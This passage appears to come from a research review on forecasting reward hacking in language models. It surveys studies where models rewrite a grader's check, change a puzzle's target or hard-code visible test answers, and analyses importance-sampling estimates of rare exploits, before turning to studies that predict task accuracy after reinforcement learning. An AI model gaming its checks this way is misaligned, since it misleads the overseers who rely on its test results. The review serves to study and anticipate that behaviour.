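Khalifa and colleagues attribute the effect to the proportion of hacks alone. But in sets of equal size, the number of hacks rises with the proportion, from 100 at 5% to 400 at 20%, so separating the two requires sets of different sizes. Llama-3.2-3B hacked about 80% of the time after fine-tuning on a set with 100 hacks among 2,000 examples, and less than 20% of the time after fine-tuning on one with about 190 among 15,599. The set with fewer hacks but a higher proportion of them led to more hacking, which supports the explanation based on proportion. However, the larger set also contained about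 eight times as many honest solutions, which may have lowered the hacking rate because a model that has learned to solve the puzzles has less to gain from cheating.

A second group's results, however, suggest that the number of hacks in the fine-tuning data may matter as well as their proportion. In *Right in the Right Way*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026) used the same environment with 15,000 training examples, 10% of them hacks. Qwen2.5-3B hacked little after fine-tuning alone, but its hack rate was above 96% after reinforcement learning. That is about twice the rate Khalifa and colleagues got from the same model with 2,000 examples and the same proportion of hacks, though the two groups' training set-ups also differed in other ways.

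Neither result shows that the demonstrations caused Qwen2.5-3B to hack, because it also learned to hack without them. It hacked in about 60% of its answers after reinforcement learning alone, but in only about 19% when it was first fine-tuned on the set with 5% hacks. Fine-tuning on this set appears to have reduced its hacking, probably because the other 95% of the examples taught it to solve the puzzles. The dose comparison has no arm fine-tuned on 2,000 honest solutions, so it doesn't show how much hacking to expect after fine-tuning without hacks. For the small models, it shows that a 10% dose produces more hacking than a 5% dose, but not whether a 5% dose produces more than a 0% dose.

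Whether a model acts on even a strongly planted tendency to hack depends on the training that follows. Khalifa and colleagues started from the contaminated version of Qwen2.5-7B and held its hacking rate below 20% by penalising detected hacks during reinforcement learning. Damani and colleagues trained a second model to distinguish the demonstrations from the learner's own answers, then multiplied the exploitable reward by the second model's estimate of the probability that an answer was a demonstration. Hacking rose briefly around step 30, when hacks were presumably still rare enough for the second model to mistake them for demonstrations, and then fell to about 1%. When trained on the exploitable reward alone, the same fine-tuned model ended with a hacking rate above 96%.

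### What a demonstration teaches

A model that has seen demonstrations may have learned one specific trick. Khalifa and colleagues found almost no overlap between the hacks used by Qwen2.5-7B, which had seen o4-mini's hacks, and those used by Qwen2.5-3B, which had learned from reinforcement learning alone. The 7B model rewrote the check in practically every hack, as o4-mini had done. The 3B model never changed the check and instead changed the target. Given the puzzle above, it worked out that 96 + 83 + 6 − 10 is 175, replaced the target of 57 with 175 and submitted that.

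The 7B model's hacking rate also depended more on how the researchers sampled its answers. It hacked 96.3% of the time when it always chose the most likely next token and 85.0% of the time with ordinary random sampling, compared with 60.7% and 60.0% for the 3B model. Khalifa and colleagues interpret this as the 7B model collapsing onto one stereotyped response. The difference in model size may explain some of this, but the choice of trick is hard to explain without the demonstrations.

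Some evidence suggests that the models learned more than the trick. The researchers tested three of them on HumanEval, a set of programming exercises, showing them up to three tests per exercise and hiding the rest. A monitoring model then flagged hacks among the solutions that passed the visible tests. In Qwen2.5-7B, the share flagged rose from 3% before fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to 38% afterward, and in Qwen2.5-Coder-7B it rose from 4% to 41%. Most of these hacks hard-coded the visible answers, which is a different exploit from rewriting a check. Part of the rise could come from a loss of coding skill, because a model that solves fewer exercises honestly has a higher share of hacks among its passing solutions even if it hacks no more often. On LeetCode problems, the shares after training were only 10% to 14%.

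Qwen3-8B is the most interesting of the three for forecasting because its share on HumanEval was still 3% after fine-tuning and rose to 17% only after reinforcement learning. A behavioural test on new tasks between the two stages would have found almost nothing.

A planted tendency may also look different inside the model from one that arose naturally. Several groups have asked whether model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to show some behaviour, are good stand-ins for naturally trained models. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compared 33 model organisms with the models they came from. The method averages the difference in activations over the first five tokens of 10,000 random web pages, which are unrelated to the planted behaviour, and translates the result into words. For a model trained on false facts about baking, the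 words were about cooking. An AI agent given this information identified specific details of the training more than 30 times better than agents that could only chat with the models. If a planted tendency shows up this clearly in unrelated text, a probe could detect it easily and still fail on a tendency acquired during pretraining.

The paper suggests that these traces come from fine-tuning data in which every example shares a theme, and reports that mixing in unrelated text mostly removes them. In Countdown-Code, all the examples are arithmetic puzzles, but at most a fifth are hacks. The easily readable trace would therefore probably be about puzzles and appear at every dose of hacks, including zero. Comparing models fine-tuned at different doses should be less vulnerable to this problem than comparing a fine-tuned model with the original.

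Planting a behaviour can also make it harder to read with interpretability tools. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) compared models that showed the same quirks equally often but had acquired them through seven training methods. The tools' success depended strongly on the training method, and a more realistic method often produced less readable models. Distillation, which trains a new model to imitate one that already has the quirk, could greatly reduce readability. Fine-tuning on o4-mini's solutions is also a form of distillation, so the tendency in Countdown-Code may not be easy to read.

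Damage to the model's general abilities may be part of the explanation. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) re-examined 19 such models with the logit lens, a tool that turns intermediate activations into likely next words. The logit lens revealed the quirk more clearly in models that had kept more of their general knowledge (a rank correlation of 0.76). A reading that fails on a damaged model might therefore have worked on a healthy one. How well a reading detects planted hacking depends on how the researchers planted it, so tests that use a single planting method can't show how well the reading would work on an ordinary checkpoint.

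### Estimating a hack too rare to sample

In its study of rare hack rates, EleutherAI also planted a tendency to hack. The researchers switched to supervised fine-tuning of GPT-OSS-20b after largely failing to get Qwen3 models to hack through reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning let them run many more experiments, gave a more predictable learning curve and avoided persistent software problems with reinforcement learning on GPT-OSS-20b.

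Their problems come with deliberately flawed graders, each vulnerable to one kind of exploit, and the prompt includes a hint from which the model could work out the flaw. One grader skips all its tests if the code contains a certain phrase. Another passes the expected answer to any function that accepts it. A secure grader then checks whether the code works. The researchers saved checkpoints as the model learned from examples of exploits and took their measurements at eight of those checkpoints, so every forecast uses measurements from one point in fine-tuning to predict what the model will do at a later one.

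The technique, importance sampling, estimates the probability of a rare event by making the event more common and then correcting for that change. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) tested it on small models, where it beat both plain sampling and a method that extrapolates from the model's internal activations. The rare event in that paper was a single unlikely token, whereas EleutherAI's is a whole program that exploits a grader, usually after a long stretch of reasoning.

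For a problem $t$, the researchers take openings $y_i$ from some other source $q$ that favours exploits, have the model continue each one, and record whether the finished answer $x_i$ is an exploit ($E_t(x_i) = 1$) or not ($E_t(x_i) = 0$). With $m$ attempts, the estimate is

$$\hat{p}(E \mid t) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} E_t(x_i)\,\frac{p_n(y_i \mid t)}{q_n(y_i \mid t)}$$

where $p_n$ is the probability that the model itself would write that opening of length $n$, and $q_n$ is the probability that the other source would. The fraction counts each exploit for less if the model would rarely have begun that way.

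Suppose a model opens one in 10,000 answers by discussing the grader's flaw, and half of those answers end in an exploit. The exploit rate is then 0.005%, and someone sampling the model directly would need about 60,000 answers for a 95% chance of seeing one exploit. Now suppose the other source writes this opening half the time. Out of 100 attempts, 50 begin with it and 25 end in an exploit. Each exploit gets a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002, so the estimate is 25 × 0.0002/100 = 0.005%, which matches the true rate.

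The estimate becomes unreliable if there is a second route to the exploit. Suppose the model begins 20% of its answers with an ordinary plan, and one in 500 of those answers still produces an exploit. This route adds 0.04%, eight times as much as the first. But if the other source writes the ordinary plan only once in 1,000 attempts, a researcher would need about 500,000 attempts to see one such exploit. A study with 100 attempts will almost certainly miss it and report 0.005% when the true rate is 0.045%. If such an exploit does turn up among the 100, it gets a weight of 0.2/0.001 = 200 and pushes the estimated probability above 2, which is impossible. The estimates would average to the true rate over endless repetitions, but nearly all of them are too low.

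### Openings from a donor model

A good opening has to lead to exploits while remaining something the model might plausibly write. EleutherAI obtains such openings with a method it calls reasoning interpolation. The researchers fine-tune a copy of the model, called the donor, on problems followed by exploits, with no reasoning in between. When they then let the donor reason before it answers, it still produces an exploit about 34% of the time, and its reasoning generally reveals the intention. Because the fine-tuning never trained the reasoning directly, the donor should still reason much as the original model does. The researchers use the first words of the donor's reasoning as the openings.

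The researchers compared these openings with ones from a donor model in another family (Qwen3-8B) and ones they asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 to write. The log-probabilities below measure how likely each kind of opening was under the first checkpoint, and values closer to zero mean more likely.

| Source of the opening | Log-probability, 5 words | Exploits, 5 words | Log-probability, 100 words | Exploits, 100 words |
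|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donor from the same model | −15.8 | 4.1% | −145.9 | 18.6% |
| Donor from another family | −44.5 | 3.8% | −264.9 | 3.8% |
| Written by Claude | −28.8 | 0.5% | −327.9 | 0.9% |

A log-probability of −15.8 corresponds to about one chance in 7 million, which is low but normal for one exact string of words. At −44.5, the chance is about one in 20 billion billion. The related donor's openings were the most natural at both lengths and led to the most exploits. A developer could use the method only for known exploits, because training the donor requires worked examples of each.

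To check the estimates, the researchers sampled the model without any opening, usually 64 times per problem. The last two columns cover the four kinds of exploit that did not appear in these samples at the first three checkpoints. These exploits are generally more complicated.

| Checkpoint | Estimate, all kinds | Sampled rate, all kinds | Estimate, four late kinds | Sampled rate, four late kinds |
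|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000000003 | 0.00029 | 0.0000000000017 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.00005 | 0.0030 | 0.000074 | 0 |
| 15 | 0.00000005 | 0.0045 | 0.00000009 | 0 |
| 25 | 0.00031 | 0.011 | 0.00081 | 0.00099 |
| 44 | 0.012 | 0.066 | 0.0075 | 0.040 |
| 100 | 1.1 | 0.44 | 0.88 | 0.39 |

At the first three checkpoints, the estimates for all kinds together were two to five orders of magnitude too low. The first sampled rate is uncertain because it is based on about two exploits in some 10,000 attempts, but that uncertainty can't explain a gap this large. The estimates were also erratic, falling by a factor of a thousand between checkpoints 6 and 15 while the sampled rate rose by half. EleutherAI explains that each early estimate was based on only one to ten successful exploits, weighted very unequally. By checkpoint 100 the estimate exceeded 1, probably because a few heavily weighted exploits dominated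 it, as in the invented example.

For the four late kinds, the estimate was close to the sampled rate as soon as there was one. That might mean the method works better for complicated exploits, which a model is less likely to find by accident. But EleutherAI points out that the estimates for all kinds were converging around then.

The early failure probably occurred because the donor's openings follow a deliberate route to the exploit, while most of the model's early exploits looked accidental. The openings mention the exploit almost at once, often within the first four words. When an exploit-related word appeared in the model's own reasoning, it was typically 74% of the way through at checkpoint 15 and still 41% of the way through at checkpoint 44.

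### Sixteen cases from two models

In a small test, the trend in these estimates predicted which exploits would emerge. EleutherAI fitted a line to the estimates from the first two or three checkpoints for each kind of exploit and used its slope to predict whether the model would go on to use that exploit in more than 10% of its answers. The model did so in 6 of the 16 cases. The slope achieved an AUC of 0.90 at the first cutoff and 1.00 at the second, where all 6 of those cases had higher slopes than any of the other 10. With openings from the unrelated donor, the AUCs were 0.63 and 0.82, and with Claude's they were 0.27 and 0.52.

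The 16 cases appear to be eight kinds of exploit in each of two models. The researchers set aside two other kinds, including hard-coded answers, because they often came from poor code rather than an intention to cheat. One model, trained on exploits, later used six of the eight kinds. The other, a control trained on ordinary coding and mathematics, used none. EleutherAI warns that this made the task too easy, since it mostly required telling the exploit-trained model from the control.

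A rule that ignores the kind of exploit can still get a high AUC. If it gives every case from the exploit-trained model a score of 1 and every case from the control a 0, it orders 48 of the 60 pairs correctly and ties on the other 12. With ties counting half, its AUC is 54/60, or 0.90, the same as importance sampling achieved at the first cutoff. At the second cutoff, importance sampling did better, ranking the two exploits that the trained model didn't take up below the six that it did. A random ordering of the eight would do this one time in 28. The result is encouraging, but it rests on two negative cases in a single fine-tuning run, and EleutherAI draws no firm conclusion from it.

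This reading of the 16 cases fits the numbers, but the post contradicts itself on two points. Another passage says all ten negatives came from control models, in which case the rule that ignores the exploits would score a perfect 1.00. The post also says the exploit-trained model learned from different kinds of exploit from those in its test, yet one passage names the test problems as its training set, and the stated number of passes through the data fits that set better. If the model did train on the test exploits, the forecast was of behaviour the researchers were directly teaching it.

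The comparison also omits the slope of the plain hack rate. That rate rose tenfold between checkpoints 1 and 6 in the exploit-trained model, and the control never learned to exploit, so plain sampling might also have distinguished the two models. Importance sampling would still have an advantage for the four kinds of exploit that plain sampling hadn't yet found. It also needed fewer answers, one to three per problem for each checkpoint and length of opening.

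### Testing a reading on planted tendencies

Neither study took a measurement from activations before reinforcement learning, but the Countdown-Code models would be a good first test of such a measurement. A researcher could take it from two versions of Qwen2.5-7B, one fine-tuned on honest solutions and the other fine-tuned with 1.2% hacks. If the two values are the same, the measurement doesn't distinguish a model that will hardly ever hack from one that will hack almost every time, and there would be little reason to trust it elsewhere.

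Passing this test would mean less, because the measurement may only be detecting that the model was fine-tuned on examples of someone rewriting a check, rather than a tendency to hack. Llama-3.1-8B helps to distinguish these possibilities because it was fine-tuned on the same examples but didn't hack under the same reinforcement learning. If the measurement rises as much in Llama as in Qwen, it is probably responding to the examples. The measurement would also have to predict hacking better than the hack rate after fine-tuning does, and that rate may already be around 1%.

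EleutherAI's design is better suited to testing estimates of rare hack rates. Fine-tuning raised the hack rate fairly smoothly from about 3 in 10,000 to 61%, so researchers can compare an estimate with the sampled rate over most of that range. The design can't validate a forecast about reinforcement learning, because the fine-tuning examples show the model exploits that it would have to find for itself during reinforcement learning.

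The same test now looks feasible under a real reward. In *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), reinforcement learning on hackable tasks raised GPT-OSS-20b's hack rate from 3% to 38% on coding problems whose tests can't be passed honestly. Researchers could apply EleutherAI's estimates to early checkpoints from several such runs, including some that end in hacking and some that don't.

Tests on models with planted tendencies cannot show whether a measurement detects a tendency that arose in pretraining. In the two studies, only Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B learned to hack without demonstrations, and the 3B model did it by changing the target, which the planted models almost never do. A measurement developed on models that rewrite the check could rank them correctly by dose and still give Qwen2.5-3B a low value.

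## Many-checkpoint studies that predict task performance after reinforcement learning

Researchers would need to measure many ordinary starting checkpoints and run reinforcement learning from each to learn whether a measurement detects tendencies that arose in pretraining. Several groups have done this for task performance, usually accuracy in mathematics or programming. Their results show how well a measurement taken before reinforcement learning can forecast performance afterward, and that a predictor that works for one set of checkpoints can predict in the wrong direction for another. The results aren't evidence about hacking, because the groups planted no loophole in their rewards.

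### Accuracy and pass@k

Companies often give fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to separate teams, and the first team passes on whichever model scores highest. In *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025) tested whether that model is also the best after reinforcement learning. They fine-tuned Llama3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-NeMo-12B-Instruct on worked mathematical solutions in many different ways, then ran GRPO at least four times from each resulting model. They measured the final models' accuracy, averaged over seven mathematics benchmarks. A single run took up to five days, and the project used more than a million GPU-hours.

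They compared three predictors, all available before reinforcement learning. Accuracy is the share of sampled answers that are correct. Generalization loss measures how poorly the model predicts worked solutions it hasn't trained on, and it rises when a model starts to memorise its examples. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of $k$ sampled answers to a problem is correct. If $c$ out of $n$ sampled answers are correct, the estimate for that problem is

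$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

where the fraction is the chance that $k$ answers picked from the $n$ are all wrong. The researchers drew 256 answers per problem and set $k$ to 64. A problem with 3 correct answers out of 256 has an accuracy of 1.2% but a pass@64 of 58%.

Accuracy and pass@64 can rank two models in opposite orders. A model that always solves half the problems and never solves the rest has an accuracy of 50% and a pass@64 of 50%. One that solves every problem 5% of the time has an accuracy of 5% and a pass@64 of 96%. GRPO can train the second model on every problem, because some of its rollouts will eventually be correct. The first model provides no learning signal, because its rollouts for any given problem all earn the same reward.

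To test the predictors on unseen models, the researchers fitted a line from each predictor to final accuracy on a random selection of about half the fine-tuned models, then used it to predict the other half. They repeated this 100 times. In each cell below, the first number is the rank correlation with final accuracy, and the second is the average $R^2$ (the share of the variation that the predictions account for) in the unseen half.

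| Base model and what varied | Fine-tuned models | Accuracy | Pass@64 | Generalization loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, number of examples and epochs | 16 | 0.75 / 0.64 | 0.95 / 0.88 | 0.94 / 0.88 |
| Mistral, number of examples and epochs | 10 | 0.78 / 0.29 | 0.92 / 0.57 | 0.90 / 0.79 |
| Llama, choice of examples | 17 | 0.69 / 0.58 | 0.94 / 0.92 | Not used |
| Mistral, choice of examples | 12 | 0.70 / 0.73 | 0.98 / 0.98 | Not used |

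Accuracy was a fair predictor, but pass@64 ranked the models better in all four comparisons. Accuracy tended to be misleading when the researchers had trained on the same examples for many epochs or on only the shortest solutions, because both practices raised accuracy before reinforcement learning and left less room for improvement during it. The researchers didn't use generalization loss to compare models trained on different selections of examples, because the loss would then also reflect how much each training set differed from the held-out solutions.

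Kang and colleagues trained hundreds of models, but each row of the table covers only 10 to 17 starting points. Four or more runs from each of 55 starting points would make over 200 models. Each rank correlation in the third row is the average of three correlations, one for each level of fine-tuning budget, and each of those compares even fewer models. With so few starting points, the $R^2$ values depend heavily on how the models are split into halves. For Mistral in the second row, they vary by about 0.3 between splits, so the gap between 0.57 and 0.79 may be noise.

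The outcome is also the best score from at least four runs, each evaluated at least four times. Taking the best score discards unlucky runs, which probably strengthens the correlations, but it also hides how much the runs differ. That suits a team that can keep its best run, but a developer worried about hacking needs to know what a typical run will do.

Fine-tuning a third base model, Qwen3-4B, on more examples substantially raised its accuracy before reinforcement learning but hardly changed its accuracy afterward. The researchers present these results as examples and leave them out of the correlations, which therefore cover only the two base models where the effect of fine-tuning lasted through reinforcement learning.

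### Starting from pretraining checkpoints

In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) pretrained a one-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens and ran GRPO directly from checkpoints saved along the way. Starting from a checkpoint with only 4 billion tokens of pretraining, GRPO raised accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, from about 2% to about 18%. Checkpoints with a higher pass@k before GRPO generally had a higher pass@k afterwards, both on GSM8K and on the harder MATH problems. The paper shows this relationship in a plot, but doesn't report a correlation coefficient or test it on held-out checkpoints.

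Part of the relation would appear with almost any predictor, because more pretraining improves both the checkpoint and its performance after reinforcement learning. The number of pretraining tokens might have predicted the outcome just as well. The PRIME score is similarly confounded with the training step. Final performance also includes what the checkpoint could already do before reinforcement learning. A model four times as large began and ended with higher accuracy on MATH but gained no more from reinforcement learning than the small one. Adding 10 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text to the small model's pretraining increased its gain. Starting performance therefore predicted final performance better than it predicted the gain.

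For checkpoints between 4 and 10 billion tokens, the result also depended on the seed. In one pair of runs from the 4-billion-token checkpoint, the training rewards were nearly identical, but one run improved greatly on GSM8K while the other barely gained accuracy and got worse at pass@32. Bansal and colleagues report the favourable seeds for these early checkpoints, so those points in the plot show achievable rather than typical results. The dependence on the seed had disappeared by 10 billion tokens.

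Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, made the comparison cheaper by using chess. They pretrained small models on records of human games, fine-tuned them on sequences of candidate moves, and then used GRPO on puzzles, with a reward of 1 only if every move was right. Their 36 combinations of pretraining and reinforcement learning covered four model sizes, from 20 million to 680 million parameters. For each run they fitted the accuracy $R$ on puzzles as a function of the computation $C$ spent on reinforcement learning:

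$$R(C) = R_{\text{ref}} + B\,(\log_{10} C - \log_{10} C_{\text{ref}})$$

$R_{\text{ref}}$ is the fitted accuracy at a chosen budget $C_{\text{ref}}$, and $B$ is the gain from each tenfold increase in computation. The fit separates a model's accuracy at that budget from its rate of improvement.

Pretraining loss, which measures how poorly a model predicts human moves, strongly predicted the level of accuracy after reinforcement learning. Lower loss went with higher accuracy, with a rank correlation of 0.93 in absolute value at the smallest budget and 0.99 at the largest. These levels are points on fitted lines, and some may lie beyond the end of a run. The speed $B$ rose with the logarithm of the number of pretraining tokens (a correlation of 0.84). When the researchers left out each run in turn, they could predict it well from the others. They found a similar pattern in 14 checkpoints of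 a language model trained on mathematical text, though all came from one main pretraining run.

Pretraining loss tracked accuracy after a large amount of reinforcement learning more closely than it tracked accuracy just before reinforcement learning. Detecting a latent propensity requires a measurement that similarly corresponds better to what training brings out than to what the model already shows. The comparison doesn't establish that loss predicts final accuracy better than starting accuracy does, and loss is a very general measure of how well a model has learned its data. But loss is at least an example of a strong predictor that doesn't come from counting successes.

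### When the more accurate checkpoint learns less

In a smaller experiment on code, checkpoints with higher accuracy before reinforcement learning tended to perform worse after it. Aphale and Liu (2026), in *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-3B on 5,000 programming problems and saved five checkpoints between 1 and 5.8 epochs. They ran 400 steps of GRPO from each checkpoint and repeated the whole procedure with three seeds. The table gives averages over the seeds.

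| Epochs | Entropy before | Accuracy before | Best pass@10 during GRPO | Pass@10 after GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.227 | 15.1% | 0.806 | 0.597 |
| 1.9 | 0.163 | 16.3% | 0.750 | 0.643 |
| 2.9 | 0.156 | 15.9% | 0.671 | 0.594 |
| 3.8 | 0.171 | 17.3% | 0.608 | 0.566 |
| 5.8 | 0.120 | 18.7% | 0.481 | 0.553 |

Over the 15 combinations of checkpoint and seed, accuracy before training had a rank correlation of −0.75 with the best pass@10 during training. The checkpoint that was most accurate before training performed worst. Entropy had a correlation of +0.69.

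Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over the options for the next token:

$$H = -\sum_v p_v \ln p_v$$

Here $p_v$ is the probability of token $v$, and the natural logarithm means entropy is measured in nats. A model that is certain of the next token has an entropy of zero, and one evenly split between two tokens has an entropy of 0.69. The drop in the table, from 0.227 to 0.120, is like going from a 94–6 split between two tokens to a 97.4–2.6 split. Aphale and Liu measured entropy only at the point where the answer begins, which takes a single pass through the model per problem and no sampling.

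Low entropy can limit exploration because a model that keeps giving nearly the same answer produces groups where every rollout passes or every rollout fails, and such groups give GRPO no signal. If rollouts are independent and each is correct with probability $p$, the chance that a group of $g$ carries no signal is

$$(1-p)^g + p^g.$$

This study uses groups of eight, so more than half of the groups carry no training signal once accuracy drops below 8.3%. In one run from the 5.8-epoch checkpoint, accuracy fell to 2% by step 200. At that accuracy, about 85% of groups would carry no signal. The model's entropy was collapsing over the same period.

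This explains why the run got stuck better than it explains why accuracy fell. At 18.7% accuracy, only about 19% of groups would provide no training signal, compared with 27% for the 1-epoch checkpoint at 15.1%. The formula assumes that all problems are equally hard, so a repetitive model might have more groups without signal than these estimates suggest. But before GRPO, the 5.8-epoch checkpoint solved 70% of the test problems at least once in ten attempts, compared with 66% for the 1-epoch checkpoint, so a shortage of correct answers at the start probably did not cause the decline.

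Entropy may also be a proxy for the length of fine-tuning. The average best pass@10 falls with each increase in the number of epochs, so the number of epochs ranks the five checkpoints perfectly. Entropy ranks them less accurately because it rises at 3.8 epochs while pass@10 keeps falling. Measuring entropy would therefore not have helped a researcher rank these checkpoints if they already knew how long each had been fine-tuned.

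The size of the reversal also depends on which outcome is measured. The best pass@10 during training differs by more than 32 percentage points between the shallowest and deepest checkpoints. In the more thorough evaluation after training, which used 128 answers per problem instead of 20, the difference is in the same direction but only about 4 points, and the 1.9-epoch checkpoint scores highest.

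A single run with artificially raised entropy shows that high entropy alone doesn't make a checkpoint a good starting point. The researchers repeated the 5.8-epoch fine-tuning with label smoothing, which trains a model to reserve a little probability for every token in its vocabulary. This gave the highest entropy in the study and raised accuracy to 60%, but the best pass@10 during GRPO was only 0.214, the lowest of all. Most of the added probability went to tokens that make no sense, so the model's answers became more varied without containing more useful alternatives.

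### Hundreds of starting points with the same ending

In *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning*, Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026) compared far more starting points and found no correlation. They fine-tuned OLMo-2-1B on GSM8K solutions containing deliberate errors, such as a wrong operator or a missing step. They produced 361 fine-tuned models by varying the kind of error, its position, whether it affected the reasoning or the final answer, and the share of corrupted examples. They then trained each model with GRPO on correct rewards.

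Before GRPO, the model fine-tuned on clean solutions solved 43.6% of test problems within two attempts, while those fine-tuned only on corrupted solutions averaged 13.8%. After GRPO, nearly all reached about 60%, and the worst was 1.8 percentage points below the clean version. The correlation between accuracy before and after GRPO was between −0.063 and 0.0002, depending on how many attempts the researchers allowed.

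No predictor could have done well on these 361 models, because they all performed nearly the same after GRPO. Much of the remaining difference may be chance, since the paper describes no repeated runs from the same configuration. Other starting points led to different results. GRPO reached only 35% without fine-tuning, and 69.3% after fine-tuning on eight incorrect sums in the correct format. The researchers conclude that fine-tuning mainly taught the model how to format an answer, and that corrupted solutions taught this as well as clean ones. The 361 models, by contrast, differed in a way that GRPO could easily correct.

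### Why the correlations differ in sign

The sign of a correlation can depend on which checkpoints are included. Aphale and Liu also trained a larger model, DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B. Its accuracy before GRPO (35% to 41%) and its best pass@10 during GRPO (0.86 to 0.89) were both higher than Qwen's. Among the five Qwen averages, the rank correlation between accuracy before GRPO and best pass@10 is −0.9. Adding the four DeepSeek averages changes it to about +0.6. Aphale and Liu warn against comparing absolute scores between the two models, so the combined correlation isn't a finding about them, but it shows how a difference between model families can hide the opposite relation within one family.

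The correlation also depends on why the checkpoints differ. Pretraining checkpoints differ mainly in how much they have learned, which helps them both before and during reinforcement learning. In the Qwen comparison, accuracy varied by less than four percentage points and rose because the model had trained on the same 5,000 problems more times, so higher accuracy was mostly a sign of overtraining. Kang and colleagues varied the number of examples as well as the number of epochs, so accuracy partly reflected useful learning and the correlation stayed positive.

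The amount of reinforcement learning can also change the ranking. Misra and colleagues trained until performance levelled off, which gave weak starting points time to catch up. If they had stopped early, starting accuracy might well have predicted the result. *Beyond Validation Loss* (Sun, Simchowitz and Song, 2026) reports such changes in robot-control policies. When checkpoints succeeded about equally often in a single attempt, the one with higher pass@k at large $k$ did better after further training. But some much earlier checkpoints, with lower success rates and higher pass@k, overtook the others only after long reinforcement learning runs. The best checkpoint depended on the task and the training budget.

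A task affects the correlation partly through how much room it leaves for scores to differ. The DeepSeek checkpoints were so far above the 8.3% threshold that none collapsed, and they all finished within about four percentage points of one another. The paper contrasts a perfect rank correlation for DeepSeek with the −0.75 for Qwen, but the DeepSeek figure is the correlation between pass@10 before and after reinforcement learning. When accuracy is the predictor, as it is for Qwen, the correlation across the four DeepSeek averages is only about 0.3. In the chess study, strong models approached the maximum score on easy puzzles, which made their improvement look slow.

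Finally, the sign of the correlation can depend on the number of attempts in pass@k. In the Qwen comparison, the correlation between the best pass@10 during GRPO and the measurement taken before GRPO was −0.75 for accuracy (pass@1), −0.54 for pass@10 and +0.57 for pass@64. More fine-tuning made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve, but slightly reduced the number it could solve at all. Pass@64 is more sensitive to the second effect. It ranged only from 0.897 to 0.932 across these checkpoints, so a developer would need many samples to tell them apart.

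### Using the same design for hacking

The problems Bansal and colleagues had with random seeds would be worse in a study of hacking, because some runs may never produce a rare hack. Researchers would therefore need to do several runs from each checkpoint and report all of them, not just the one with the most hacking.

Researchers should also test their predictions on checkpoints they didn't use for fitting, as Kang et al. and Shen et al. did. But neighbouring checkpoints from one pretraining run are nearly identical, so predicting one from those on either side is easy. Predicting checkpoints from a separate pretraining run or another base model would be a harder test, and judging by the pooled Qwen and DeepSeek figures, the result could be different.

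The failures of accuracy and entropy are a reason to compare several predictors, including trivial ones such as the number of pretraining tokens or fine-tuning epochs. Pass@k has a direct counterpart for hacking, the share of prompts on which at least one of $k$ answers is a hack. This share can differ between checkpoints with the same average hack rate. Suppose two checkpoints both hack in 0.1% of their answers. If the first hacks equally often on every prompt, it will hack at least once in 64 attempts on about 6% of prompts. If the second hacks 10% of the time on one prompt in a hundred and never on the rest, it will do so on only about 1% of prompts. A researcher can calculate both the average rate and the share from the same samples.

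This counterpart cannot distinguish between checkpoints whose samples contain no hacks. If 256 answers to every prompt are clean, the estimate is zero for every $k$ up to 256. That rarely happens with task performance. Even the checkpoint that Bansal and colleagues took after 4 billion tokens solved about 2% of GSM8K problems, so they could measure the behaviour they wanted to predict before reinforcement learning began. A forecast of hacking from clean samples would have no such starting value. Shen and colleagues found that reinforcement learning could bring out correct chess moves that had been unlikely before, but they counted any move with a probability below 5% as unlikely, whereas Qwen3-4B hacked or tried to hack in only 0.09% of its answers before training in the `run_tests()` environment.

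Entropy can be measured even when there are no hacks, but it isn't clear whether low entropy should predict more hacking or less. A model with low entropy tries fewer alternatives, so it may be less likely to find an exploit. But it may also fail to solve the task for the same reason, and then any hack would earn a larger advantage. None of these studies tested which effect is stronger. A strong correlation between entropy and task performance wouldn't show this either, because checkpoints that learn the task well could hack more or less than others.

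The results of Misra and colleagues suggest that researchers should record how soon hacking takes over as well as the final hack rate. If nearly every checkpoint hacks by the end of training, as happened in all ten of Wong and colleagues' runs on hard problems, the final rates will differ too little to correlate with a measurement taken before reinforcement learning, but the checkpoints might still differ in how soon hacking takes over.

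## Other explanations for why some checkpoints hack and others do not

Suppose a researcher takes a reading from thirty checkpoints, trains each one under the same exploitable reward, and finds that the checkpoints with higher readings hack more. The reading may have detected a latent propensity to hack, but anything else that raises both the reading and later hacking would produce the same correlation, and checkpoints differ in many ways. Under some of these other explanations, the reading would still give developers a useful warning, but under others it would fail to predict hacking in checkpoints from a different source.

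### Ability

A more capable model is better at carrying out an exploit. For example, it can work out that the grader calls a missing function and write a replacement that runs. It is also better at the task, so it has less to gain from cheating. Studies of finished models show both effects. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) hid the solution to a Wordle game in the file system at six levels of difficulty, from easily accessible to encrypted and buried in a dense directory tree. The models cheated less often when the file was harder to reach. Two of the five models, qwen-3.6 and kimi-2.5, cheated in all 30 runs at the easiest level and in none at any harder level. Their willingness to cheat probably didn't disappear between one level and the next, so much of that drop may be due to skill or effort.

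*SpecBench* (2026) found the opposite relation on long coding tasks. Nearly all the models did well on the visible tests, but the scores of models that did better on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, dropped less on the hidden tests. Some of that drop probably comes from honest code that generalises badly, which would make weak models appear to hack more than they do.

During reinforcement learning, the two effects could combine so that hacking is most likely at middling ability. Here are three invented checkpoints from one model, with advantages for a large group of rollouts:

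| Checkpoint | Hacks per 10,000 answers | Share of answers earning reward | Advantage of a hack | Hacks × advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 1 | 2% | 7 | 7 |
| Middle | 10 | 20% | 2 | 20 |
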